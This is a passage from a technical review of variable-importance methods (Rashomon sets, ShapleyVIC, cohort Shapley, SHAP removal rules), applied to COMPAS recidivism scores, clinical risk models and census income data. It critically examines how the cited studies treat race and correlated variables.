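A different sample of defendants would produce a different Rashomon set. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, showed how much the set can vary using a simulated dataset of 124 cases. They drew 500 bootstrap samples and found every good decision tree for each, with counts ranging from ten to over ten thousand. Model class reliance was just as unstable. For one variable, it ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no reliance. An analyst would call the variable dispensable based on the first sample but essential based on the second.

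Their solution is the Rashomon importance distribution. For each bootstrap sample, the computer finds the Rashomon set and calculates, for every value k, the share of its models that give the variable an importance of at most k. The distribution is the average of these shares over all the samples.

Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many good models it produces. Suppose one sample has ten good models, eight of which rely on a variable, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 do. The distribution gives a probability of (80% + 20%)/2 = 50%. Pooling all the models would give about 20%, because nearly all of them come from the second sample. With 738 bootstrap samples, there is 95% confidence that the estimate of any one such probability is within 0.05 of the value from unlimited resampling.

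In four simulations, ranges from this method contained the true importance in new datasets about 95% of the time. The ranges were also more similar from one dataset to the next than those from model class reliance and the variable importance cloud. On a scale where 1 means identical ranges, their median similarity was 0.69, while the other two methods both stayed below 0.55 on the datasets with noise.

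They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in 14,614 infected cells. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. The model class reliance range for the gene included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, because a single good tree without the gene brings the lower end to zero.

For Broward County, this method would redraw the defendants as well as the models, so an unusual test set would no longer shift all the scores unnoticed. The results would still depend on the margin and on counting every model in a set equally. Interpreting them as a variable's importance in the real process also requires assuming that models with nearly the right loss have nearly the right importance scores.

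### Larger sets and missing variables

Computing whole Rashomon sets has become easier. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists small decision trees in order of their loss and compares variable rankings from the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On one bank dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a Kendall's tau of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, slightly worse than a random order. The ranking from the best 100 trees reached 0.64, so a moderate number of models can capture much of what a very large set shows. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saves the 1,000 best logistic regressions that use only a few variables, and reports the lowest, average and highest reliance on each variable, along with the reliance in the best model. An analyst who saves the best models like this does not need a random draw like the one in ShapleyVIC.

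Examining more models cannot make up for a variable that nobody recorded, such as the undetected crimes in Dong and Rudin's thought experiment. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show the effect of missing variables with credit data. The share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance seemed important when it was the only variable, but the interval for its importance included zero once other variables were added.

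Their method, UNIVERSE, computes an interval for a variable's importance that allows for missing variables. For each value of a missing variable, some model based on the recorded variables would predict best. The analyst assumes an upper limit on the loss of these models on the full data, and the method includes every model within that limit. It then raises the limit to allow for the finite sample. With 6,493 cases, a set of at most 10,000 models and 95% confidence, this adds about 3.1 percentage points to the permitted error rate. The interval runs from the lowest importance score in the enlarged set to the highest, and is widened further to allow for error in each score.

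The guarantee holds only if the analyst's limit is high enough, which the data cannot confirm. If undetected crime had a large effect on reoffending, the limit for Broward County would have to be high, and the interval for race might become too wide to be useful.

Rashomon sets can also help an agency choose a model. *Variable Importance Clouds* suggests that if some good models do not rely on race or gender, an agency should use one of those and accept the small loss of accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly searches equally accurate models for RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia, to find those that discriminate less between several groups. But equally accurate models often give the same prisoner different predictions, so the choice of model can determine whether a prisoner counts as high risk.

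## Clinical risk models: creatinine in intensive care and race in cardiac arrest

Hospital measurements often overlap, unlike the six Broward variables, which are almost unrelated to one another. Ning and colleagues also tried ShapleyVIC on 20,000 adults from MIMIC-III, a later version of the intensive-care database that Williamson and Feng used. The 21 variables were age, vital signs and blood tests, some of which measure nearly the same thing, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit. Ning and colleagues call the outcome 24-hour mortality, but their summary table compares the 1,741 patients who died with those discharged alive, which suggests that the outcome was death at any time in hospital.

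Ning and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 17,000 of the patients, drew 350 models whose loss was at most 5% above the minimum, and computed SAGE values on the other 3,000 patients.

### Creatinine's place in the ranking

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It ranked 14th by mean absolute SHAP in the best model, although very high levels had a strong effect on some patients' predictions. After pooling, it ranked 13th, with an interval above zero. Six of the top seven variables were the same with and without pooling.

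Creatinine's importance varied widely across models, which the pooled score does not show. Some of the more accurate models relied heavily on it, and Ning and colleagues identified them by ranking the variables within each model. They compared every pair of variables, counted a win when one variable's importance exceeded the other's by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, and ranked the variables by number of wins. With 21 variables there are 210 pairs per model, and the method does not correct for multiple comparisons.

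Creatinine ranked in the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. When Ning and colleagues pooled only those 19, creatinine came sixth, and haemoglobin and haematocrit fell. Some of that rise is automatic, because they selected the models for ranking creatinine highly. The share of such models, about 5%, also depends on how the computer samples them. Still, a hospital that preferred to rely on creatinine could use these models with little loss of accuracy.

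### The rule for correlated variables

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much a variable overlaps with the others:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variable's variance that a linear regression on the other variables explains. In a linear regression, this overlap multiplies the variance of the variable's coefficient by the variance inflation factor (VIF). The VIF is 1 for a variable unrelated to the rest, 2 if the others explain half its variance and 10 if they explain 90%. Every VIF in the Broward data was below 1.1, but 11 of the 21 variables in the intensive-care data had VIFs above 2.

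For those 11 variables, Ning and colleagues replaced each SAGE value with its absolute value before pooling. They hypothesised that large negative values for correlated variables are artefacts. The SAGE software uses marginal removal, which ignores correlation.

A small example supports them. Suppose the outcome is x₁ − 0.5x₂ plus noise, both variables have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so each has a VIF of 2.8. The model has exactly the right coefficients. With squared error, the scores are:

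| Variable | Conditional SAGE | Marginal SAGE | Marginal SAGE after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| x₂ | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The model depends on x₂, but the marginal score for x₂ is negative. If x₂ is revealed first, the model predicts a low outcome for people with a high x₂. Those people usually also have a high x₁, and therefore a high outcome, so the error rises by 0.55. If x₂ is revealed second, the error falls by 0.25. Averaging the two contributions gives a score of −0.15. The rule corrects the sign of the score but not its size, and the scores no longer add up to the model's gain in accuracy.

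### How absolute values turn noise into importance

A SAGE value can also be negative because the variable makes the model's predictions worse. In the earlier coin example, the unrelated variable scored −0.01 and the related one +0.01. Under the rule, both would score +0.01, and the unrelated variable would score even higher if the model used it more and predicted worse as a result.

Random error causes trouble too, because absolute errors do not average to zero, as with mean absolute SHAP. Suppose a variable's true scores average exactly zero over 350 models, and each estimated score has a standard error of 0.001. If the errors are normal and independent, Ning and colleagues' pooling formulas give these typical 95% prediction intervals:

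| Standard deviation of true scores between models | Original scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0001 to 0.0001 | 0.0007 to 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | −0.0020 to 0.0020 | 0.0010 to 0.0012 |
| 0.004 | −0.0079 to 0.0079 | −0.0012 to 0.0078 |

With absolute scores, a variable that is useless in every model passes the significance test. If the true scores are also normally distributed, a variable with an average score of zero passes whenever the standard deviation of the true scores between models is less than about twice the standard error of a score. Taking absolute values reduces the spread of the scores, so the formula underestimates the variance between models, often as zero.

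In the intensive-care study, 16 variables were significant and only ten were exempt from the rule, so at least six of the 16 had their scores converted to absolute values. These variables may well be important, but a positive interval is poor evidence that they are. Creatinine could be one of them, since it overlaps with blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function. The cut-off is also abrupt, so a score of −0.01 counts against a variable with a VIF of 1.9 but in favour of one with a VIF of 2.1.

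Ning and colleagues call the rule pragmatic and say that its value on other data still needs investigation. *ShapleyVIC*, the software guide by Ning, Niu and colleagues (2024), nevertheless makes the adjustment for correlation a standard step. An analyst could avoid the adjustment by treating overlapping measurements as one player, or by estimating conditional SAGE, which gives x₂ a positive score in the example.

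### Choosing variables for a risk score

Analysts mostly use the intervals to decide which variables to drop. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with 388,576 admissions to Singapore General Hospital, to build a score that clinicians can add up by hand to predict death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. Every variance inflation factor was below 2, so absolute values weren't needed.

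Of 41 candidate variables, 20, including race and gender, had intervals that were not entirely above zero. A score using six of the other 21 variables had an AUC of 0.756. Scores based on a random forest's ranking had AUCs of 0.739 with six variables and 0.759 with 16.

The intervals contributed little to this result. When Ning and colleagues ranked all 41 variables without filtering any out, they got the same six. The gain came mainly from including metastatic cancer, which ShapleyVIC ranked second and the random forest ranked 16th. Manually replacing the time spent waiting for a bed with metastatic cancer in the forest's list also gave an AUC of 0.756.

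### Race and survival after cardiac arrest

A later study, *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2024), focuses on race. It covers 7,490 adults in Singapore whose hearts stopped outside hospital between 2009 and 2019 and restarted after resuscitation. Of these, 1,154 (15.4%) survived for 30 days or until discharge. The 20 variables describe the patient, the arrest, the ambulance's timing and the treatment before hospital.

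The cardiac arrest study used 4,494 patients for training and 2,996 for testing. In a logistic regression on all 20 variables, ten were significant, including race. In the ShapleyVIC analysis, which used 250 models, 13 variables were significant, but race was not. The heart's first recorded rhythm was the most important variable, followed by the use of an advanced airway. Gender had the 11th-highest score, but its interval was wide and included zero.

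The table shows survival in the full dataset and the odds ratios from Model A, an 11-variable logistic regression. An odds ratio of 0.64 means that a Malay patient's odds of survival are 36% lower than those of a Chinese patient with the same values for the other variables.

| Group | Patients | Survived | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,163 | 15.3% | 1 (reference) |
| Malay | 1,196 | 13.0% | 0.64 (0.48 to 0.86) |
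| Indian | 804 | 16.9% | 0.74 (0.53 to 1.03) |
| Others | 327 | 22.0% | 1.07 (0.67 to 1.70) |

If Model A predicts a 15% chance of survival for a Chinese patient, it predicts about 10% for an otherwise identical Malay patient. Ning and colleagues question the significance of race and consider ShapleyVIC's result more plausible. But the coefficient for Malay patients is about three standard errors from zero, which is hard to attribute to chance.

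The regression tests whether race adds anything once the other variables are known, while ShapleyVIC tests whether race would improve accuracy in almost any model within the 5% margin. That margin is loose here too. If the best model's loss is about 0.30, models with odds ratios for Malay patients anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 can fall within it. Many of these models exaggerate or reverse the difference between the groups, which lowers SAGE values.

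The same difference explains the results for treatment. Neither medication nor epinephrine (adrenaline) was significant in the regression, but both were important according to ShapleyVIC. About 97% of patients who received any medication received epinephrine, so each variable adds almost no information once the other is known. Without epinephrine in the regression, medication had an odds ratio of 0.49 (interval 0.40 to 0.61).

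Some of ShapleyVIC's other findings may come from the rule for correlated variables. The ambulance's response time is largely the sum of the time from call to dispatch and the time from dispatch to arrival. All three variables had low but significant importance, close to zero for the two component times. Taking absolute values, as the rule does, would produce this pattern from noise. The main text gives no VIFs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

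### Predicting survival with and without race

Ning and colleagues built Model A by backward selection, which starts with all the variables and removes them one at a time, as long as this improves a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. For Model B, they first discarded the seven variables that were non-significant under ShapleyVIC, then used the same procedure on the rest. The table compares the two models on the test patients, with 95% intervals. Sensitivity is the share of survivors the model identifies, and specificity is the share of deaths it identifies.

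| Measure | Model A, 11 variables with race | Model B, 9 variables without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 (0.840 to 0.879) | 0.861 (0.842 to 0.881) |
| Sensitivity | 0.793 (0.755 to 0.834) | 0.820 (0.749 to 0.849) |
| Specificity | 0.795 (0.729 to 0.846) | 0.762 (0.704 to 0.858) |

The paper also reports that Model B classified 83.3% of patients correctly, which doesn't fit the other figures. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and with 15.4% of patients surviving, it should be about 77%.

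Model B predicts as well overall as Model A with fewer variables, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race. Model B also leaves out the response time and the time the ambulance spent at the scene, and it adds defibrillation. Refitting Model A without race would have been a cleaner test and would not have required ShapleyVIC.

### Smaller samples

Ning and colleagues also tested ShapleyVIC on a smaller sample of 2,500 patients. The results were mostly the same, apart from some reordering of the top ten variables and changes in significance for gender, bystander use of a defibrillator and journey time to hospital. The logistic regression lost two variables that had ranked seventh and ninth.

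With 500 patients, the regression found only four variables significant. ShapleyVIC still picked out most of the important variables, but it also found gender and bystander defibrillation significant, which it had not with the larger training set. In three more samples of 500, the regression consistently found only the advanced airway and the first rhythm significant, while ShapleyVIC again recovered most of its original list. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that false positives became more likely as samples shrank. They say ShapleyVIC performed reasonably with 250 patients but was unstable with 150, and suggest using the bootstrap to check stability in such small samples.

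A sample of 150 would contain only about 23 survivors, and the regression has about that many coefficients to estimate. The true importances are unknown, so these checks can only measure agreement with the larger analysis, including any mistakes in it.

Stability is also not clearly a virtue here, because intervals should widen when there are fewer data, and the regression was right to lose significant variables. ShapleyVIC's margin stays at 5% regardless of the number of patients, whereas the margin that reproduces an ordinary confidence interval for a coefficient is nine times as large with 500 patients as with 4,494. ShapleyVIC can be useful for drawing up a shortlist in a small study, but its intervals don't fully reflect how small the study is.

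### Is the model without race fairer?

Ning and colleagues argue that analysts should test race rather than exclude it from the start, because exclusion "misses the opportunity to obtain data-driven evidence" about its role. This is a reasonable argument for collecting and examining data on race, since a health service should want to know if survival differs between groups after adjustment for treatment and circumstances. In this study, however, they relied on a non-significant interval to set aside a difference that the regression had detected.

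They also say that ShapleyVIC does not directly assess or improve fairness. The main text reports no results by ethnic group, so readers cannot tell from it whether Model B works equally well for Chinese, Malay and Indian patients. Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied models of heart attack and stroke risk, warn that strong overall accuracy can hide substantial differences between demographic groups.

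Reporting the AUC for each group would help but would not be enough. The test set contains roughly 480 Malay patients, of whom about 60 survived, so the 95% interval for their AUC would be about ±0.06. More importantly, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If Model B overstates every Malay patient's odds of survival by the same factor, the AUC within that group does not change. Detecting that error requires comparing predicted with actual survival in each group. If the odds ratio of 0.64 in Model A is real, Model B may well make this error.

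The remaining variables may also act as proxies. Model B uses bystander CPR, and Plumb and Jackson (2025), in *Is there an association between 30 day mortality from OOH Cardiac Arrest*, a study from Hampshire in England, note that people from non-white backgrounds are less likely to receive it, though Singapore may differ. Bystander CPR has an obvious medical reason to be in the model, unlike a postcode that merely stands in for a group. But if one group receives it less often, the model will predict lower survival for that group without using race. Whether that is unfair depends on what the predictions are for, and Ning and colleagues present both models as demonstrations, not for clinical use.

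### Extending the method to neural networks

ShapleyVIC draws its models from the estimated distribution of a regression's coefficients, which a neural network doesn't provide. Ning, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, generate nearly optimal networks in two stages:

1. They train networks with different penalties on large weights and keep those with a loss within 5% of the minimum.
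2. They train these networks briefly on subsets of the data, each defined by one variable, such as patients in one age band. They again discard any network whose loss is too high.

They also replace SAGE with mean absolute SHAP, using its ordinary standard error over the patients explained. The pooling works as before.

ShapleyVIC was tested on models that used 17 variables to predict death within 30 days for 46,318 emergency patients admitted to Singapore General Hospital in 2017. Age, blood pressure and creatinine were the most important variables, while gender and race scored close to zero. An ordinary SHAP analysis of the best network gave similar results. When variables were added to a model in order of importance, accuracy rose more smoothly with ShapleyVIC's order than with the order from the best network.

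The change of measure matters more than the change of model. Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a model uses a variable, so the new version is better at revealing reliance on race, but an interval above zero no longer indicates that the variable improves predictions.

nliulab's *ShapleyVIC* project page lists a 2023 study that applied the method to mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease. Computing time is one obstacle to wider use. *SHAPoint* (2025), which proposes another way to build risk scores, describes ShapleyVIC as computationally intensive, though it credits the method with guarding against overstating importance based on one model. The cardiac-arrest analysis took about 17 hours on 15 processor cores. Ning and colleagues' guide advises reducing the data to fewer than 50 variables first, for example by discarding those with high p-values, which brings back the single-model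 test that ShapleyVIC was meant to improve on.

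## Recidivism scores without access to the model: cohort Shapley

Most of the methods described so far require running the model on altered inputs or fitting new models. Outsiders cannot run COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. They have only ProPublica's records of each defendant's characteristics, COMPAS score and later arrests. Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, can be computed from such records alone.

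### Averages over similar people

To explain the prediction for one person, the target, the analyst forms a cohort for every set S of variables. The cohort contains everyone who resembles the target on all the variables in S. When S is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset. The target belongs to every cohort, so none is empty. The value v(S) is the cohort's average prediction.

The Shapley formula then applies as usual. A variable gets a large score if restricting the cohort to people who resemble the target on that variable changes the average a lot. This is conditional removal on the recorded cases, except that it conditions on similar values rather than equal ones.

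The analyst defines similarity separately for each variable. For a category such as gender, it usually means having the same value. For a number such as age, it can mean being within a fixed distance of the target's age or in the same age band.

With exact matching, each variable's scores average to zero over the whole dataset, so these averages can't rank the variables. Mase and colleagues instead compute scores from the squared difference between the cohort's average prediction and the dataset's average. Averaged over the dataset, these new scores divide the variance of the predictions among the variables.

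### Eight people worked by hand

Suppose a score rates people as high risk (1) if they have many prior arrests and low risk (0) otherwise. It ignores which of two groups they belong to.

| Person | Group | Prior arrests | Rating | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | many | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | many | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | many | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | few | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | many | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B | few | 0 | 1 |
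| 7 | B | few | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | B | few | 0 | 0 |

Person 3, whom the score wrongly rated as high risk, has these cohorts:

| Variables matched | Cohort | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| group | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| prior arrests | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| both | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

For the rating, the scores are:

- Group: ½ × (0.75 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.125
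- Prior arrests: ½ × (1 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.375

The unused variable receives credit because it is correlated with prior arrests, as in the earlier example of group and postcode. Three of the four people in A have many prior arrests, compared with one of the four in B.

Cohort Shapley can also explain the outcome, using the same cohorts. Group then scores −0.042 and prior arrests 0.208. By linearity, each variable's score for the residual (outcome minus rating) is its outcome score minus its rating score, which is −0.167 for both variables. A negative residual means that people reoffended less than their ratings implied.

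Even a very slight dependence between variables is enough to give an unused variable a nonzero score. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives an example with three yes/no variables. The unused variable scores zero if all eight combinations of values are equally common, but 2/63 (about 0.03) if one combination never occurs.

### Race and the COMPAS scores

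In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) applied the method to COMPAS. They kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants among 6,172 people in ProPublica's data. COMPAS places each defendant in one of ten risk bands, and they counted bands 5 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending. They used five variables, with exact matching on each:

- prior offences, in five categories (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 and more than 10)
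- age, in three categories (under 25, 25–45 and over 45)
- whether the charge was a felony
- race
- gender

According to ProPublica, COMPAS did not take race as an input. The table shows the average effect that cohort Shapley attributed to race, in percentage points. A false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS rated as high risk but who did not reoffend, and a false negative is a defendant whom it did not rate as high risk but who reoffended.

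| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| Actual reoffending | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| Residual (actual minus predicted) | −3.5 | +5.4 |
| False positive | +2.2 | −3.3 |
| False negative | −1.4 | +2.1 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white defendant. The effect was larger among men (+7.2 points for Black men and −11.2 for white men) than among women (+4.5 and −6.5). For false positives and false negatives, a few individuals had effects opposite to those of most of their group.

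The last two rows count errors as a share of all defendants in the group. The usual false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend. When Mase and colleagues restricted the analysis to those people, the disadvantage for Black defendants was clearer.

Gender had a larger effect on the residual than race. Being a woman lowered actual reoffending by 8.5 points but the prediction by only 0.2, so women reoffended much less than predicted.

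### Where the credit for race comes from

By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the five variables' average effects add up to the whole gap between the groups. COMPAS's high-risk rate was about 24.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for the other group. Cohort Shapley attributes 16.8 of those points to race, 4.0 to prior offences, 3.0 to age, 0.7 to the type of charge and 0.1 to gender.

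Race comes first in one fifth of the orders, and in those it receives credit for the entire gap. To average 16.8 points over all orders, it must average about 15 points in the rest, where the cohorts already match on at least one other variable. Much of the gap therefore remains between people with similar values for some of the recorded variables.

Since COMPAS did not use race, this remainder must come from inputs that correlate with race and that the matching does not capture. COMPAS used more information than ProPublica's data contain. The categories are also coarse, so a person with one prior offence matches a person with three. If Black defendants tend to have more prior offences within a category, race receives the credit for the difference. *Variable importance without impossible data* cites Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), who found no evidence that COMPAS depends on race except through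 age and criminal history. If they are right, finer categories for these two variables should shift much of the credit away from race.

### Do the residuals show bias?

The residual compares a yes/no label with what happened, so it can exaggerate a small difference in risk. Suppose a score correctly gives everyone in one group a 51% risk of reoffending and everyone in another a 49% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels all of the first group high risk and none of the second. The average residual is then −0.49 in the first group and +0.49 in the second, even though the risk estimates are correct. The race effects on the residual therefore don't establish that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' probability of reoffending.

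The error rates are hard to interpret for a related reason. ProPublica based its charge of bias on a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Critics replied that these differences follow from the groups' different rates of reoffending. Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders. If half of one group reoffends, its false positive rate must be 40%. If 40% of the other group reoffends, its false positive rate must be about 27%. A score can't equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no errors.

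Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They say that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and that experts need to decide which defendants and which errors matter.

### Bootstrap uncertainty

A Bayesian bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions was used to estimate sampling error. Each repetition gives every defendant a random positive weight with an average of 1, rather than drawing defendants with replacement, and recalculates the scores. Because no defendant is left out, the method can also show the uncertainty in one defendant's scores.

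Mase and colleagues report that the effects of race on the residual were significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for white defendants, overall and within each gender. They show the bootstrap results only as plots, without numerical intervals.

A rough check supports them. Residuals lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1. The data contain about 3,170 Black and 2,110 white defendants, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average residuals is at most 2.8 points. The race effects in the table differ by 8.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance, even though the Shapley values also use smaller matched cohorts, whose averages are noisier.

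The bootstrap keeps the COMPAS scores fixed, which is right for an audit of scores already given. It does not account for uncertainty from the choice of variables and categories. It also fails for very small cohorts. If a cohort contains only the target, reweighting never changes its average, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty even though such a cohort provides the least information.

### Small cohorts and the similarity threshold

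The five COMPAS variables have 120 possible combinations, so a fully matched cohort contains 44 people on average, though some combinations are much rarer. With more variables, cohorts shrink quickly. For example, if a dataset has 506 cases and unrelated variables each match a third of them, matching on three variables leaves about 19 cases, and matching on six usually leaves only the target.

Once the target is alone in the cohort, v(S) equals the target's own prediction and no further variable can change it. Credit therefore goes to whichever variables isolate the target first, even if they are meaningless. Suppose an analyst explains person 3's rating in the example using prior arrests and a randomly assigned case number. Matching on the case number leaves only person 3, so v is 1 for either variable alone and for both together. Each variable receives 0.25, even though the score uses only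 prior arrests.

A tight threshold on a precisely measured variable, such as income to the nearest dollar, has the same effect. A very loose threshold makes everyone similar, so the variable scores zero. Between these extremes, coarse bands give stable averages, but correlated variables can receive credit for the effects of differences within a band. For related statistical problems, *Variable importance without impossible data* cites research that found little benefit from more than about five bands, or about ten when the relationship is not linear. An analyst can also repeat the audit with several thresholds to see whether the ranking changes.

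Mase and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold is a burden, but they prefer it to estimating conditional removal with another black box because a threshold lets the people affected see whom the audit compared them with.

### Impossible combinations

Mase and colleagues use only recorded cases mainly because marginal removal can create impossible ones, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. They measured how often this happens by drawing each variable separately from its own distribution. They called a synthetic case realistic if at least one real case resembled it on every variable. At one similarity threshold, 86% of synthetic *Titanic* passengers were realistic, but only about 13% of synthetic neighbourhoods in a Boston housing dataset were. More than 90% of real, held-out Boston neighbourhoods passed the same test. Marginal removal usually copies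 all the missing values from one case, so it preserves more of the relationships between variables and should produce somewhat more realistic cases.

Such cases can affect an explanation. One Boston neighbourhood had many large plots and little crime, and the model predicted a house price of about $28,400. Mase and colleagues first filled in missing values with the dataset's averages, a simple form of marginal removal. This combined the large plots with an average crime rate, and the prediction fell to about $14,200. No neighbourhood in the data resembled that combination. Crime became the most important variable, although cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important.

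Cohort Shapley had the opposite problem with the proportion of large plots. The model hardly used this variable, if at all, but it received a high score because it was correlated with a measure of residents' social status, which the model did use.

Someone who wants to hide discrimination can also exploit impossible cases. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the hybrids that SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. This trick doesn't work on cohort Shapley because it never uses hybrids.

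### The case for each removal rule

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. The real characteristics may influence one another in unknown ways, but the program's output depends only on the entered values. To find the effect of one value, the analyst should set it and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. Marginal removal uses exactly the average output that this produces. Conditional removal also changes the other values, so it mixes their effects with the effect of the one being studied.

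This argument justifies marginal removal as a description of how the program responds, but it does not show that the program's response to an impossible patient is relevant to a real one.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend conditional removal. In their view, v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction given only the variables in S, which under squared error is the conditional average. They argue that treating dependent variables as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They estimate the conditional averages by modelling how the variables depend on one another or by giving more weight to recorded cases close to the target.

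Both the marginal and the conditional rule were bound to do well in their supporters' experiments, which judged each rule by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested the rules on linear models, and the score they took as correct equals the marginal SHAP value. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy by closeness to the conditional Shapley values. Gnasso, who uses conditional removal, accepts that the two rules estimate different quantities and that neither is always preferable.

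Ease of understanding is also not enough to decide which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version that draws every missing variable separately as the clearest, but drawing variables this way makes unrealistic combinations more common.

### The case against both

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a "catch-22". They object that marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs, and that conditional removal requires extra modelling and produces scores that depend on which variables the analyst includes.

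Adding a duplicate variable can change a fairness audit. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time. For a person with A = B = 1, each variable has a Shapley value of 0.375. Now suppose B is a sensitive attribute and the analyst adds a variable C that always equals B. Under conditional removal, A's value rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. The sensitive attribute now appears less than half as important, although the model's predictions are the same. The sum for B and C, 0.333, is also below B's original value.

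Other objections apply even when the variables are independent and the two removal rules agree. If a model multiplies three independent inputs that each average zero, all three always receive equal scores. For inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets one third, however unusual the value 10 is.

Shapley values can also mislead someone about how to get a better result. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 has the maximum output of 2, and the SHAP value of x is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would help, but any change in x would lower the output.

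*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a logical objection by proving that, for some yes/no functions, irrelevant variables can score higher than relevant ones. It counts a variable as irrelevant if the variable appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction.

These examples are strong evidence against treating a Shapley value as a complete explanation or as advice, but weaker evidence against using it to answer a narrow question the analyst stated in advance.

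### Which rule for which audit question?

| Audit question | Suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to the entry for race? | Marginal removal | Ability to run the model |
| Does a person's race carry information about the score they receive? | Conditional removal or cohort Shapley | Records of race and scores; conditional removal may also need the model |
| Would the score have been different if the person had been of another race all along? | A causal analysis | Assumptions about how race affects the other variables |

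For COMPAS, the answer to the first question is no if ProPublica is right about the inputs. The answer to the second is yes, but the explanation could range from redlining, the deliberate use of a proxy to disadvantage a group, to an ordinary reliance on criminal history. Mase and colleagues warn that a large cohort Shapley value for a protected variable does not prove redlining and that such a finding needs further investigation.

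Neither removal rule can answer the third question. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes dividing a variable's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other variables, which requires knowing how the variables influence one another. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If an analyst placed race before the other four COMPAS variables, race would receive credit for the entire 24.6-point gap instead of 16.8 points. The extra 7.8 points would come from the analyst's causal assumption, since the data would be the same.

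## Census incomes: how the coding of race and age changes the ranking

Analysts must decide how to encode a variable before they can score its importance. Age can be a number of years or a band such as 30 to 39, and race can have many categories or only two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much these ordinary choices change SHAP values and rankings in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*.

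### Age bands and racial categories

Hwang and colleagues used 2018 records for Virginia from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. One dataset has 46,144 people and eight variables and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other has 25,524 people and 16 variables and is used to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The models were collections of decision trees built with XGBoost.

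For age, the researchers compared exact years with bands of equal width and with bands that hold about equal numbers of people. For race, they started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and merged them into two or three. They trained a new model for each coding.

On the income data, age became less important as the age bands became fewer and wider. For some people it moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Its rank changed more often for people in one age band than for those in the others.

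The ranking must be of the model's columns rather than the eight variables, because nothing can shift 20 places in a list of eight. The model receives each category of race, occupation and so on as a separate yes/no column. Many of these columns probably score close to zero, so a shift of 20 places may reflect only a small change in importance.

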